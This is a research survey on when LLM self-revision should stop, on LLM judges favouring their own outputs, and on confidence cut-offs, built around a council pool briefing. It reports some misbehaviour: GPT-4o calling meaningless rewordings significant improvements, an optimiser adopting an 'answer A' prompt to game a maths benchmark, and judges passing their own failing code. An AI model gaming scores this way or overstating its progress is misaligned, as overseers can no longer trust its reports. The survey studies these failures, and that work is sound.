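Wu and colleagues counted a text as settled when two consecutive revisions each changed it by less than 0.02 and altered the word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts settled. This took an average of 1.38 revisions at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, and 2.42 at the default temperature. These figures mark when the small changes began, so a live system could detect that a text had settled only after the second small change.

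The average change at the default temperature closely followed an exponential curve:

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

On this curve the first revision ($t = 0$) changes about 6.6% of the characters, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%. The constant at the end means that the model keeps changing about 0.7% of the text, mostly punctuation, hyphens and minor phrasing. Even at temperature 0, where every abstract came back unchanged at least once, the tenth revision still altered 4 of the 50. Waiting for two identical drafts would therefore waste rounds, and some texts might never meet that condition.

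Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged ten of the abstracts, comparing the original with the first and tenth revisions. It chose the tenth every time. Its average score for clarity rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the original to 4.7 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth, and its average for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. It gave all three versions full marks for technical accuracy.

This is encouraging evidence that the texts improved before they stopped changing, though it comes from one model judging ten cases, and no human expert checked them. We also learn little from it about the later rounds. At temperature 0 the texts had usually stopped changing by the third revision, so the tenth revision was probably identical to the third in most cases. Comparing the third with the tenth would have tested whether continuing to revise was worthwhile.

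The set-up also favoured quick convergence. The abstracts were already published, and their authors had presumably polished them. The prompt told GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal, avoid unnecessary paraphrase and add no new information, so a model that follows it should soon run out of changes to make. Fifteen older abstracts, from 2020, behaved in much the same way, but a rough draft, or a prompt such as "make this better", would probably take longer to settle.

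### New wording without new behaviour

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave models a much looser task, and they stopped much less consistently. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. In each round the model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. Each run used one of three instructions, which were to become better, to become happier or to do whatever the model liked. Each combination of model and instruction was run three times, for a total of 54 runs, most with a limit of 20 rounds.

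Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so in one of nine. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's other runs continue to 101 versions without it stopping. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words for most of that run, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. At one step, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering" while the structure stayed the same, and GPT-4o described the result as a significant improvement.

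To find out whether such changes had any effect, Stroganov tested 20 that GPT-4o had adopted. For each, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. A judge then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. In all 20 cases the preference flipped with the order, so the judge could not tell the answers apart.

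Results from the other models show that word counts can also mislead in the opposite direction. Stroganov measured the overlap between successive prompts as the number of distinct words in both divided by the number in either. Two prompts with 100 distinct words each, 70 of them shared, have an overlap of 70/130, or 0.54, near the typical figure for GPT-4o. GPT-5.1's successive prompts mostly overlapped by 0.85 to 0.99 when it was trying to improve itself, so a rule based on wording might well have classed them as stable. Yet the prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge preferred the answers under the old prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and those under the new one in only 3.

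So a stopping rule based on changes in wording could have run forever on GPT-4o's harmless synonyms while missing a slow decline in GPT-5.1's output. Embeddings might have handled the synonyms better, but Stroganov didn't test them.

The judge in this audit was the same model that had written the prompts, so the ties may only mean that GPT-4o is bad at noticing differences between its own answers. There were also only three runs per condition, and each provider may add hidden instructions that affect when its model stops. Still, 20 ties out of 20 are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's steady reports of progress. None of the 631 notes and justifications that the models wrote while trying to improve themselves considered that a better test result might be due to chance.

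### Why the experiments disagree about extra rounds

Revision improved the abstracts and *Self-Refine*'s dialogues, had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's prompts and, if anything, slightly lowered Shrivastava's scores. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The model has something definite to fix when a program runs slowly or a required word is missing, and Hammar and colleagues likewise found that programs improved for several rounds. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports clear gains from revision in maths, mostly in the first round, but mixed results on open-ended tasks. It suggests that open-ended prompts allow many valid answers and often give the model no clear error to correct.

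Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations on ideas, code and maths in *Another Turn, Better Output?*. Vague requests to "improve it" often stopped helping after the first few turns or made correct work wrong, whereas requests for a particular quality, such as novelty or speed, reliably moved the output in that direction. Ideas changed more in meaning from turn to turn than code, which tended to grow longer with little change in meaning. A distance threshold tuned on code could therefore be far too strict for brainstorming.

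Models differ too, even on the same task. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites RefineBench, an earlier benchmark on which models differed substantially in how much they gained from revising. In *From Harm to Help*, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 53.30% to 55.16% on difficult science questions after one revision, then fell to 54.05% by the third, though very small models could benefit from a few extra passes.

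Whether another round of revision helps can also depend on which measure the user cares about. *GIER* (2025) tested five rounds of revision on checking scientific claims against evidence. The share of the relevant evidence that the model cited rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, then levelled off and fell slightly. The accuracy of its verdicts didn't change. On questions about privacy policies, the model found more of the relevant sentences in each round but also included more irrelevant ones.

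*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers gave people and models the same chance to reconsider an answer with no new information. One task was to read a film review and guess the writer's rating from 1 to 10. All five models in the main test did worse on the second attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error, for example, rose from 1.594 to 2.058. The average person's error fell from 2.431 to 1.997. On multiple-choice maths the models hardly changed, while people improved from 83.0% to 88.0%.

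Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become more certain of the right answer by rereading its own answer, because that gives it no new information. That can't be the whole explanation, since the people had no new information either. Perhaps they hadn't used everything in the question the first time. They also had more room to improve than most of the models when rating film reviews, because even their revised guesses were on average less accurate than the first guesses of four of the five models. Still, rating a review takes judgement, and judging an essay is probably more like that than like debugging a program.

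### How a briefing settles on the wrong question

A text that stops changing has reached a fixed point for one model and one set of instructions. The same text might change a great deal under other instructions. For example, the prompt from the abstracts experiment forbids new information, so a pool briefing revised under it would probably stop changing while still missing the price of the roof.

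Small distances can also hide the changes that matter most. A two-page briefing has about 6,000 characters. Inserting "not" into "the council should close the pool" adds four characters, counting the space, which is a change of less than 0.001. Adding a 100-character sentence that gives the cost of each option would be a change of about 0.016, still below the threshold of 0.02. Either edit would therefore count as evidence that the text had stopped changing, even if it made the briefing usable.

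If drafts are still changing substantially, the model is not yet repeating itself, though GPT-4o's use of synonyms shows that this may not mean progress. Once the drafts settle, repeating the same instruction is no longer worthwhile, and the system could try a different one. The results from Javaji and colleagues suggest that "set out the two options side by side with their costs" might change a briefing that had stayed the same through three rounds of "improve this", but somebody has to know that the options are missing.

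### Which draft to return

Once the loop stops, the system still has to choose which draft to return. Returning the last one is simple and does no harm if the drafts improve steadily or stop changing. Returning the highest-scoring one risks the selection error in Shrivastava's hindsight result. Yin and colleagues instead estimate when useful progress ended.

Their method compares each proposed version with the current one on the same set of questions. For each question, $X$ is $+1$ if the new version corrects a wrong answer, $-1$ if it spoils a right one and 0 if nothing changes. An imaginary gambler, like the one in the earlier account of e-processes, bets that the proposals no longer bring a worthwhile gain $\varepsilon$. Each question multiplies the gambler's wealth by

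$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a corrected answer multiplies the wealth by 0.802, a spoiled one by 1.202 and an unchanged one by 1.002. The last factor looks negligible, but over 200 questions it comes to about 1.49. Eight rounds in which nothing changes would raise the wealth from 1 to more than 20, the level at which the system stops.

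A gambler who started during the useful early rounds would lose money and might take a long time to win it back, so the method starts a new gambler every round. When one of them has 20, the method estimates that useful progress ended at the round when the richest gambler started, and the system returns the version from just before that round.

A run on LiveMath, a maths benchmark, shows that the highest-scoring version isn't always the best. After an early improvement, the system made little progress until round 16, when it adopted an instruction to answer "A" without any reasoning. Its accuracy jumped because the correct answers in the benchmark were unevenly distributed. A rule that returned the highest-scoring version would have returned this one. The betting method had already stopped at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. It can't detect cheating, and it avoided the bad version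 only because progress had stalled long before.

The method also rightly let at least one run continue. On a spreadsheet benchmark, it never stopped the run, and accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11. The evidence is weaker on an office-document benchmark that had only 24 questions for comparing versions. There, the returned version scored 32.56% on new questions, against 33.72% for the full run, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 8.72 points worse to 6.39 points better.

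An essay can't be scored on a set of 200 questions with right and wrong answers, but Stroganov's audit suggests a simple version of the earlier rule that keeps the old draft by default. A judge compares the two drafts twice, with their order swapped the second time, and the new draft replaces the old one only if it wins both times. In the audited comparisons, this rule would have rejected all 20 of GPT-4o's new prompts and favoured the new prompt in 7 of 10 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.5. For the pool briefing, it would help prevent later rewording from replacing a good draft.

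## Experiments on models judging their own and each other's work

A judge choosing between two drafts of a briefing for a councillor only has to compare them. Deciding whether to send the briefing at all is harder, because even the better draft may be no use to the councillor. The model that wrote the briefing is the most convenient judge, since it has already read the request and needs no extra set-up, but it may miss the same problems when judging that it missed when writing.

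### Whether models notice their own mistakes

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. They also pointed out that some earlier studies reporting success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

Those models are long out of date, and newer results are mixed. Dip and colleagues' small model did better at competition maths when it checked its own answers, but Tao and colleagues' models got worse at guessing film ratings when they reconsidered.

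In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured something closer to a decision to stop. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Each model then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real results.

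GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as a judge wrongly passed 128 of these failures, or 38%. When programs by unrelated models failed, it wrongly passed only 1.9% on average. Its overall accuracy as a judge was 97%, but its own programs passed about 94% of the tests, so a judge that approved everything GPT-5 wrote would have been right that often on those programs.

On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", higher reasoning effort made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a more accurate judge. But it didn't reduce the extra leniency that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 showed towards their own outputs compared with those of other models.

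### Bias or bad judging

A strong model should often prefer its own output, because its output is often better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore define self-preference as a difference:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge prefers its own output}) - P(\text{its own output is really better})$$

Suppose a judge's own output is better in 60 of 100 comparisons and the judge prefers it in 73, a bias of 13 percentage points. If the judge chose its own output in 57 of the 60 cases where it was better and in 16 of the 40 where it wasn't, it wrongly chose its own output 16 times and wrongly rejected it 3 times. The bias is the difference between these two errors. A judge could make many errors of both kinds and still have a bias of zero, so researchers often look only at the cases where the judge's own output is worse.

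A model usually writes a bad answer because it finds the question difficult, and it may then be unable to judge other answers to the same question. If it guesses, it will choose its own bad answer about half the time, which looks like favouritism even though it would choose anyone else's bad answer just as often.

To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and kept the better answer the same. The bias that remains is

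$$\Delta = P(\text{prefers its own bad answer}) - P(\text{prefers another model's bad answer})$$

Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. It chose other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, a bias of 23.3 percentage points toward its own answers.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior news summaries less often than it favoured other models' inferior ones.

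The results varied widely around that average. Almost none of the apparent bias remained in competition maths, but about 17% remained in translation, 21% on general instructions and 32% on questions that test truthfulness. More of it also tended to remain in larger models. On the general instructions, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models had no bias left, while the version with 32 billion parameters still had 11.9 of its original 22.3 points. So the control removed the least bias when the tasks were open-ended and the judges were strong, and both conditions apply when a modern system writes a briefing.

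The control also has weaknesses. Two bad answers may not be equally bad, although the results were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. On the open-ended tasks, other models decided which answer was better. Most of the judges also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Marking each criterion separately

Pombal and colleagues published their study three months later, with newer models and a different measure. It considers only criteria that an output fails and divides the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on others':

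$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient with everybody also scores 1, because the leniency cancels out. For GPT-5 on the coding tests, the ratio is 38.0% divided by 1.9%, or about 20.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria are matters of judgement, such as tone. HealthBench has no program that can check them, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference. The table gives results for six of the twelve judges.

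| Judge | Own failures passed, code | Others' failures passed, code | Ratio, code | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

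GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely missed other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio but passed more than three quarters of its own failing tests, so it would be a far worse choice for deciding when its own code is finished. Qwen 3 235B passed few failures of any kind, but mostly because it rejected many working programs. Its overall accuracy was only 65%.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of other models', a ratio of 1.54. After allowing for its general leniency, that difference gave it a bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 points. Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, so some models were slightly harder on themselves than on others. The reference vote included models from every judge's family, which probably hides some self-preference. Removing each judge's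 family from the vote raised GPT-5's ratio to 1.67.

Pombal and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- Length: on HealthBench, the ratio across all judges rose from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of a judge's outputs to 1.10 for the longest. On code it rose from 0.90 to 5.32, but on IFEval there was no clear trend.
- Familiarity: models might favour text that they find predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on code and 1.03 on HealthBench, so predictability alone did not account for the effect.
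- Self-recognition: the researchers asked each judge whether it had written the output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own work and 0.72 when it did not.

Self-recognition separates the cases best, at least for code. On HealthBench the ratio was 1.01 for outputs the judges recognised as their own and 0.78 for the others, so they treated recognised outputs about equally and unrecognised ones more harshly. The tests of familiarity and recognition covered only the nine judges with openly available weights, which excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models. A judge that correctly guesses it wrote something may also be responding to a style it would have rated highly anyway.

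### How far the rubric study answers the objection

In one part of the study, which comes close to Roytburg and colleagues' control, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only criteria that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own output as the other model's on HealthBench, and 5 to 12 times as likely on code, although each coding comparison had fewer than 250 tests. The difficulty of the criteria can't explain this difference, because both models were judged on the same ones.

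But one program may fail a test because of a subtle error while another fails the same test because it prints nonsense. Some of GPT-5's leniency may also have a simpler explanation. If it misreads a problem while writing the program, it will probably misread it the same way while judging, and so pass its own failed program without favouring its own work. The stopping rule releases faulty work in either case, but the two causes need different fixes. Disguising the author could help with favouritism, while a repeated misreading needs a judge that reads the problem differently.

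### One answer in front of eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid comparing different answers altogether. They took 620 real clinical questions from American physicians and had eight models answer each one. The same eight models then ranked all the answers from first to eighth, in random order and without names. For each answer, the bias is

$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{outside}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

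where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and $\bar{r}_{\text{outside}}$ is the average rank from the other seven. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, $D$ is 2. A model gets no credit for writing good answers, because every judge is ranking the same text.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The ranks in the table follow from the researchers' reported win rates and biases.

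| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Poor judging could explain some of these results. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers at 4.5 on average, so random errors move weak answers up and strong ones down. These errors might explain the small biases of the two Qwen models. They can't explain the results for Claude Opus 5, which moved its strong answers further up, or GPT-5.6 Sol, which moved its answers from the middle of the list to near the top.

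When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric, the average bias was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions, so the rubric wasn't causing it. Showing the models' names on 200 questions slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15. Judges evidently favour their own answers even without seeing names, so hiding names offers little protection. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

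GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their competitors, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. Its scores alone would have suggested that it was modest about its own work.

The study has no trusted verdict on which answers were better. The physicians' review is incomplete, and GPT-5.6 Sol may value a quality in its own answers that a physician would value too. The researchers also didn't check how Sol judged other models' answers of similar quality, which they would need to do to address Roytburg and colleagues' objection. Each model wrote only one answer per question.

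*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human annotators. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with responses from its own model family, the judge favoured the responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than people and unrelated judges did. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0 points, and Llama 3.3 slightly disfavoured its own.

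Together, the later studies answer much of the objection for some strong models, especially GPT-5. They don't show that every model favours itself, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which model is judging and how the researchers measure it.

Self-preference also matters less inside a revision loop than these numbers might suggest. When both drafts come from the same model, preferring its own work can't lead it to favour one over the other. Self-preference matters when the model decides whether to accept either draft, or when its draft competes with another model's. Length may be a greater concern, because revisions often make a text longer. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, on overall quality, judges chose the longer response 9.1 points more often than people did when it was at least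 twice as long, but not when the two lengths were similar. Longer responses may also contain more useful content, so this doesn't isolate a preference for padding.

### What a rubric adds and what it leaves out

A rubric replaces one vague question, such as "is this briefing good?", with several narrower ones. The generator can then repair the specific item that failed. Pombal and colleagues also found less self-preference on IFEval when judges marked criteria than when they compared two outputs directly, although giving a single score reduced self-preference about as much.

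Suppose the officer's system has a rubric with three criteria for the pool briefing, and the councillor has a need that nobody wrote down.

| Requirement | In the rubric? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The briefing fits on two pages | Yes | Pass |
| Every source exists and supports the text | Yes | Pass |
| It describes what other towns did with their pools | Yes | Pass |
| It sets out the choice between a new roof and closure in March, with both costs | No | Fail |

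The briefing scores three out of three, and all three verdicts are correct. A more accurate judge or a panel of judges from different companies would give it the same score, because the rubric doesn't cover the choice.

Adding the fourth criterion may not be enough, because the score falls only to 3/4, or 0.75, which would still pass a cut-off of 0.7. HealthBench gives its criteria different weights. A weight of 5 for the missing choice and 1 for each of the others would lower the score to 3/8, or about 0.38. The system could also refuse to release any briefing that fails the fourth criterion. Both fixes require the officer to know that the choice matters more than the page count.

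The wording of a criterion can also affect the verdict. Some HealthBench criteria are negative, so an output loses points for meeting them (for example, if it "is overly verbose"). Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference on these criteria. They also found more self-preference in conversations about emergency referrals and about communication, but the estimate for communication was very imprecise, and criteria about the quality of communication showed no extra self-preference.

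### Whether rubric verdicts match people's overall judgement

Rubric grading has less direct evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which it correlated well with human judgement, but they didn't measure the correlation themselves. They did run five of their judges on HealthBench's own test of graders, where the judges scored between 0.61 and 0.68 and a perfect score is 1. That test covers verdicts on individual criteria, so a judge could do well on it and still approve a briefing that its reader would reject.

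For each pair of responses, the annotators in *PRIMEAPE* chose the better one or declared a tie, both on overall quality and separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. They declared a tie on overall quality in 13.8% of cases, compared with 42.7% for relevance and 72.4% for truthfulness, so they often had an overall preference even when a given criterion didn't distinguish the responses. In 10.2% of the pairs, they preferred one response on one criterion and the other on another, and separate verdicts don't show which criterion should count for more.

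Mikhailov and colleagues also tested whether judges agree more with people when they assess each criterion in a separate request. On average, this made almost no difference. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate requests lowered their agreement score by 3.0 points out of 100. Separate requests may still make a verdict easier to inspect.

In the medical study, the rubric barely changed the judges' overall rankings. With and without it, they chose the same answer as the better of two 91.5% of the time. Its five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, were general, and a judge would probably consider them anyway. A more specific criterion, such as one about the price of a roof, might change the result much more, but the study didn't include anything like it.

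### Agreement with people, with and without a reference answer

Studies often report how closely judges agree with people, but the judges may be doing one of two quite different tasks. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether another text says the same thing, while a judge without one has to work out what a good answer would be.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, studied judging with a reference answer. Three human annotators and 54 models scored 1,994 answers to questions about documents, giving full, half or no credit. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

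$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. Of the 54 models, 27 reached the researchers' top tier, which required a strong correlation with the human scores and agreement at least close to the human level. The best model had a kappa of 0.813.

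Correlation alone would have been misleading, because a judge that always scores answers 0.3 points too low can rank them perfectly while rarely giving the right score. A stopping rule with a fixed threshold depends on the score, not the ranking.

So models can match people at comparing an answer with an answer key, but the pool briefing has no key, which makes *PRIMEAPE* the more relevant study. Its judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses to everyday questions, requests and summarising tasks in seven languages, with no reference answer. The five best judges had an average kappa of 0.28 with the human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve, gave the same verdict as the annotator 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0% of the time, largely because the annotators declared so many ties on safety and truthfulness. The judges beat this baseline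 by more on overall quality, but they declared far fewer ties than people did.

The fall from about 0.8 to 0.28 doesn't isolate the effect of the answer key, because the two studies used different tasks and kappa tends to be low when one verdict is very common. Only one person labelled each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, and a second reviewed the labels, so nobody knows how well two annotators would have agreed independently. If people disagree a lot about naturalness, no judge could match them all. The judges were also mostly models from 2024 and 2025.

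The same five judges agreed more with one another (kappa 0.46) than with people. In 12.8% of cases, all five gave the same verdict on overall quality and the annotator gave a different one. Unanimous approval from several models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since the models can share a blind spot. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Panels still help against a single model's self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' coding tests, a vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20.15 to 4.18. But judges from different families also passed many of the same failures, and voting can't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

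Asking the judge to explain its verdict doesn't reliably expose such errors. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' explanations, but not the responses being judged, and asked which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge had disagreed with the annotator, readers identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the annotator's from only 2%, so the explanations were coherent arguments for the wrong choice. A judge of the pool briefing could likewise explain accurately that the text is concise, well sourced and informative about other towns, and recommend sending it to a councillor even though it omits the cost of the roof.

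## Experiments on using confidence as the cut-off

A judge can explain a wrong verdict as coherently as a right one, so its explanations don't show which verdicts to trust. A confidence score might. If the score is calibrated, the harm from an error and the effort of a review determine the cut-off for release. Even a badly calibrated score has some use if wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones, because reviewers can start with the lowest scores.

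### Where the number comes from

Suppose the officer asks what year the pool opened and the model answers "1974". A system can attach a confidence to that answer in five main ways:

- Token probability: the model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the system takes the average or the lowest. This costs nothing extra.
- A stated number: the prompt asks the model for its confidence, usually from 0 to 100.
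- A true-or-false question: a new prompt shows the model the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "true" relative to "false".
- Agreement: the system asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers match.
- A probe: a small classifier predicts whether the answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Training one takes a set of answers with known results and access to the inside of the model.

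Token probability mixes up doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model may be sure of the year but unsure whether to write "1974", "in 1974" or "it opened in 1974", so each version gets a low probability even though they all mean the same. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring agreement between meanings. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes the procedure, which follows 2024 work by Farquhar and colleagues. The system samples several answers, puts two in the same group if each implies the other, and calculates

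$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$. If seven of ten answers say 1974, two say 1976 and one says 1981, and each answer counts equally, then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The score would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. The full method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, so its result could differ somewhat. With either method, a score of 0.80 isn't the probability that an answer is right, and choosing a cut-off still requires past answers known to be right or wrong.

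Answers to short questions can also vary widely in meaning. On SQuAD, a reading benchmark with short answers, *SeSE* (2025) found that the answers to about 30% of the questions fell into six or more groups by meaning.

### Good essays disagree with one another

If a model writes ten briefings about the pool, one might open with the cost of the roof, another with the March deadline and a third with attendance. No two of them imply each other, so each forms its own group and the entropy is 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples. All ten might still be good, because there are many ways to write a briefing, whereas the pool opened only once, so a wide spread of years means that most of the answers are wrong. *Automated Creativity Evaluation* uses the same measure to score creativity and treats high entropy as a good result.

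A low entropy can be just as misleading. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) discusses the prompt "Think of a food", for which a model with low entropy has settled on one food before writing its first token. No food is the right answer, so this commitment reflects the model's habits rather than correctness. Similarly, ten briefings that all leave out the choice between the roof and closure would agree on that point.

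Some of the agreement among answers to a fixed prompt also comes from the prompt's wording. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked four models five open-ended survey questions, such as what the most important problem is, 200 times per condition. Paraphrasing the question from call to call raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, more than the total entropy of the 1974 example. Changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01.

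Confidence can still help with parts of a long text. *SeSE* links whole responses to short claims, so one can check whether a claim recurs across responses. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured token-level entropy in long stories by two Qwen models and found it 12% and 19% higher in passages with consistency errors than in the stories as a whole. It suggests using such peaks to trigger a check. Entropy peaks could reveal a doubtful attendance figure in the briefing, but not the missing price of the roof, because omitted text has no tokens to measure.

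### Moving the confidence to the verdict

An essay has countless good versions, but a judge comparing two drafts has only two possible verdicts, so the probability of being right is much easier to define. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a method on this idea. Let $f(x)$ be the judge's verdict on a comparison $x$ and $c(x)$ its confidence. The system accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a cut-off $\lambda$ and otherwise abstains:

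$$\text{result}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{no verdict} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method chooses $\lambda$ so that accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at a rate the user sets:

$$P\big(f(x) = y_{\text{human}} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

For a target of 90% agreement, $\alpha$ is 0.1. A second number, $\delta$, is the accepted risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to a cut-off that misses the target. The search for the cut-off has four steps:

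1. Collect a calibration set of comparisons with human verdicts. The main experiments used 500.
2. Start with a very high cut-off, such as 0.999. Count the cases that clear it, $n$, and the cases among them where the judge disagrees with people, $k$.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
4. If the limit is within $\alpha$, lower the cut-off and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cut-off that passed.

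The upper limit is the highest rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\big\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\big\}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the limit holds with 90% certainty. The table shows part of an invented search with a 10% target.

| Cut-off | Cases that clear it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit | Within 10%? |
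|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% | No |

The search keeps 0.90 as the cut-off. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 10%, but 300 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of 11.5%.

Small samples make this much harder. Two disagreements in 40 cases is a rate of 5%, lower than the 6% for 12 in 200, but the upper limit is about 12.8%, so the cut-off fails. Even with no disagreements, at least 22 cases must clear a cut-off before the limit drops below 10%.

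Because this search tests cut-offs in a fixed order, it can return a bad one only if it accepts the first one whose true rate exceeds the target, and the probability of that is at most $\delta$. A search that tried every cut-off and kept the best-looking one would have many chances to choose a bad one by luck.

### Simulated annotators and a chain of judges

The guarantee holds for any confidence measure, but a poor one makes the system abstain on most cases. Jung and colleagues found that the usual measures gave values that were far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat assistants, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72.4% of the time. Its confidence differed from its observed agreement by about 22 percentage points on average, whether confidence was taken from token probability or from a number the model stated. For Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, the gaps were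 37 and 41 points.

They replaced these measures with simulated annotators. The prompt shows the judge a few preferences from one person and asks it to predict that person's verdict on the new comparison. The system repeats this for $N$ people and averages the probabilities:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from person } j)$$

If five simulated people prefer the first draft with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the confidence is the mean of those probabilities, 0.72. This method reduced the average gap to 9.5 points for GPT-4-turbo and 7.5 for Mistral.

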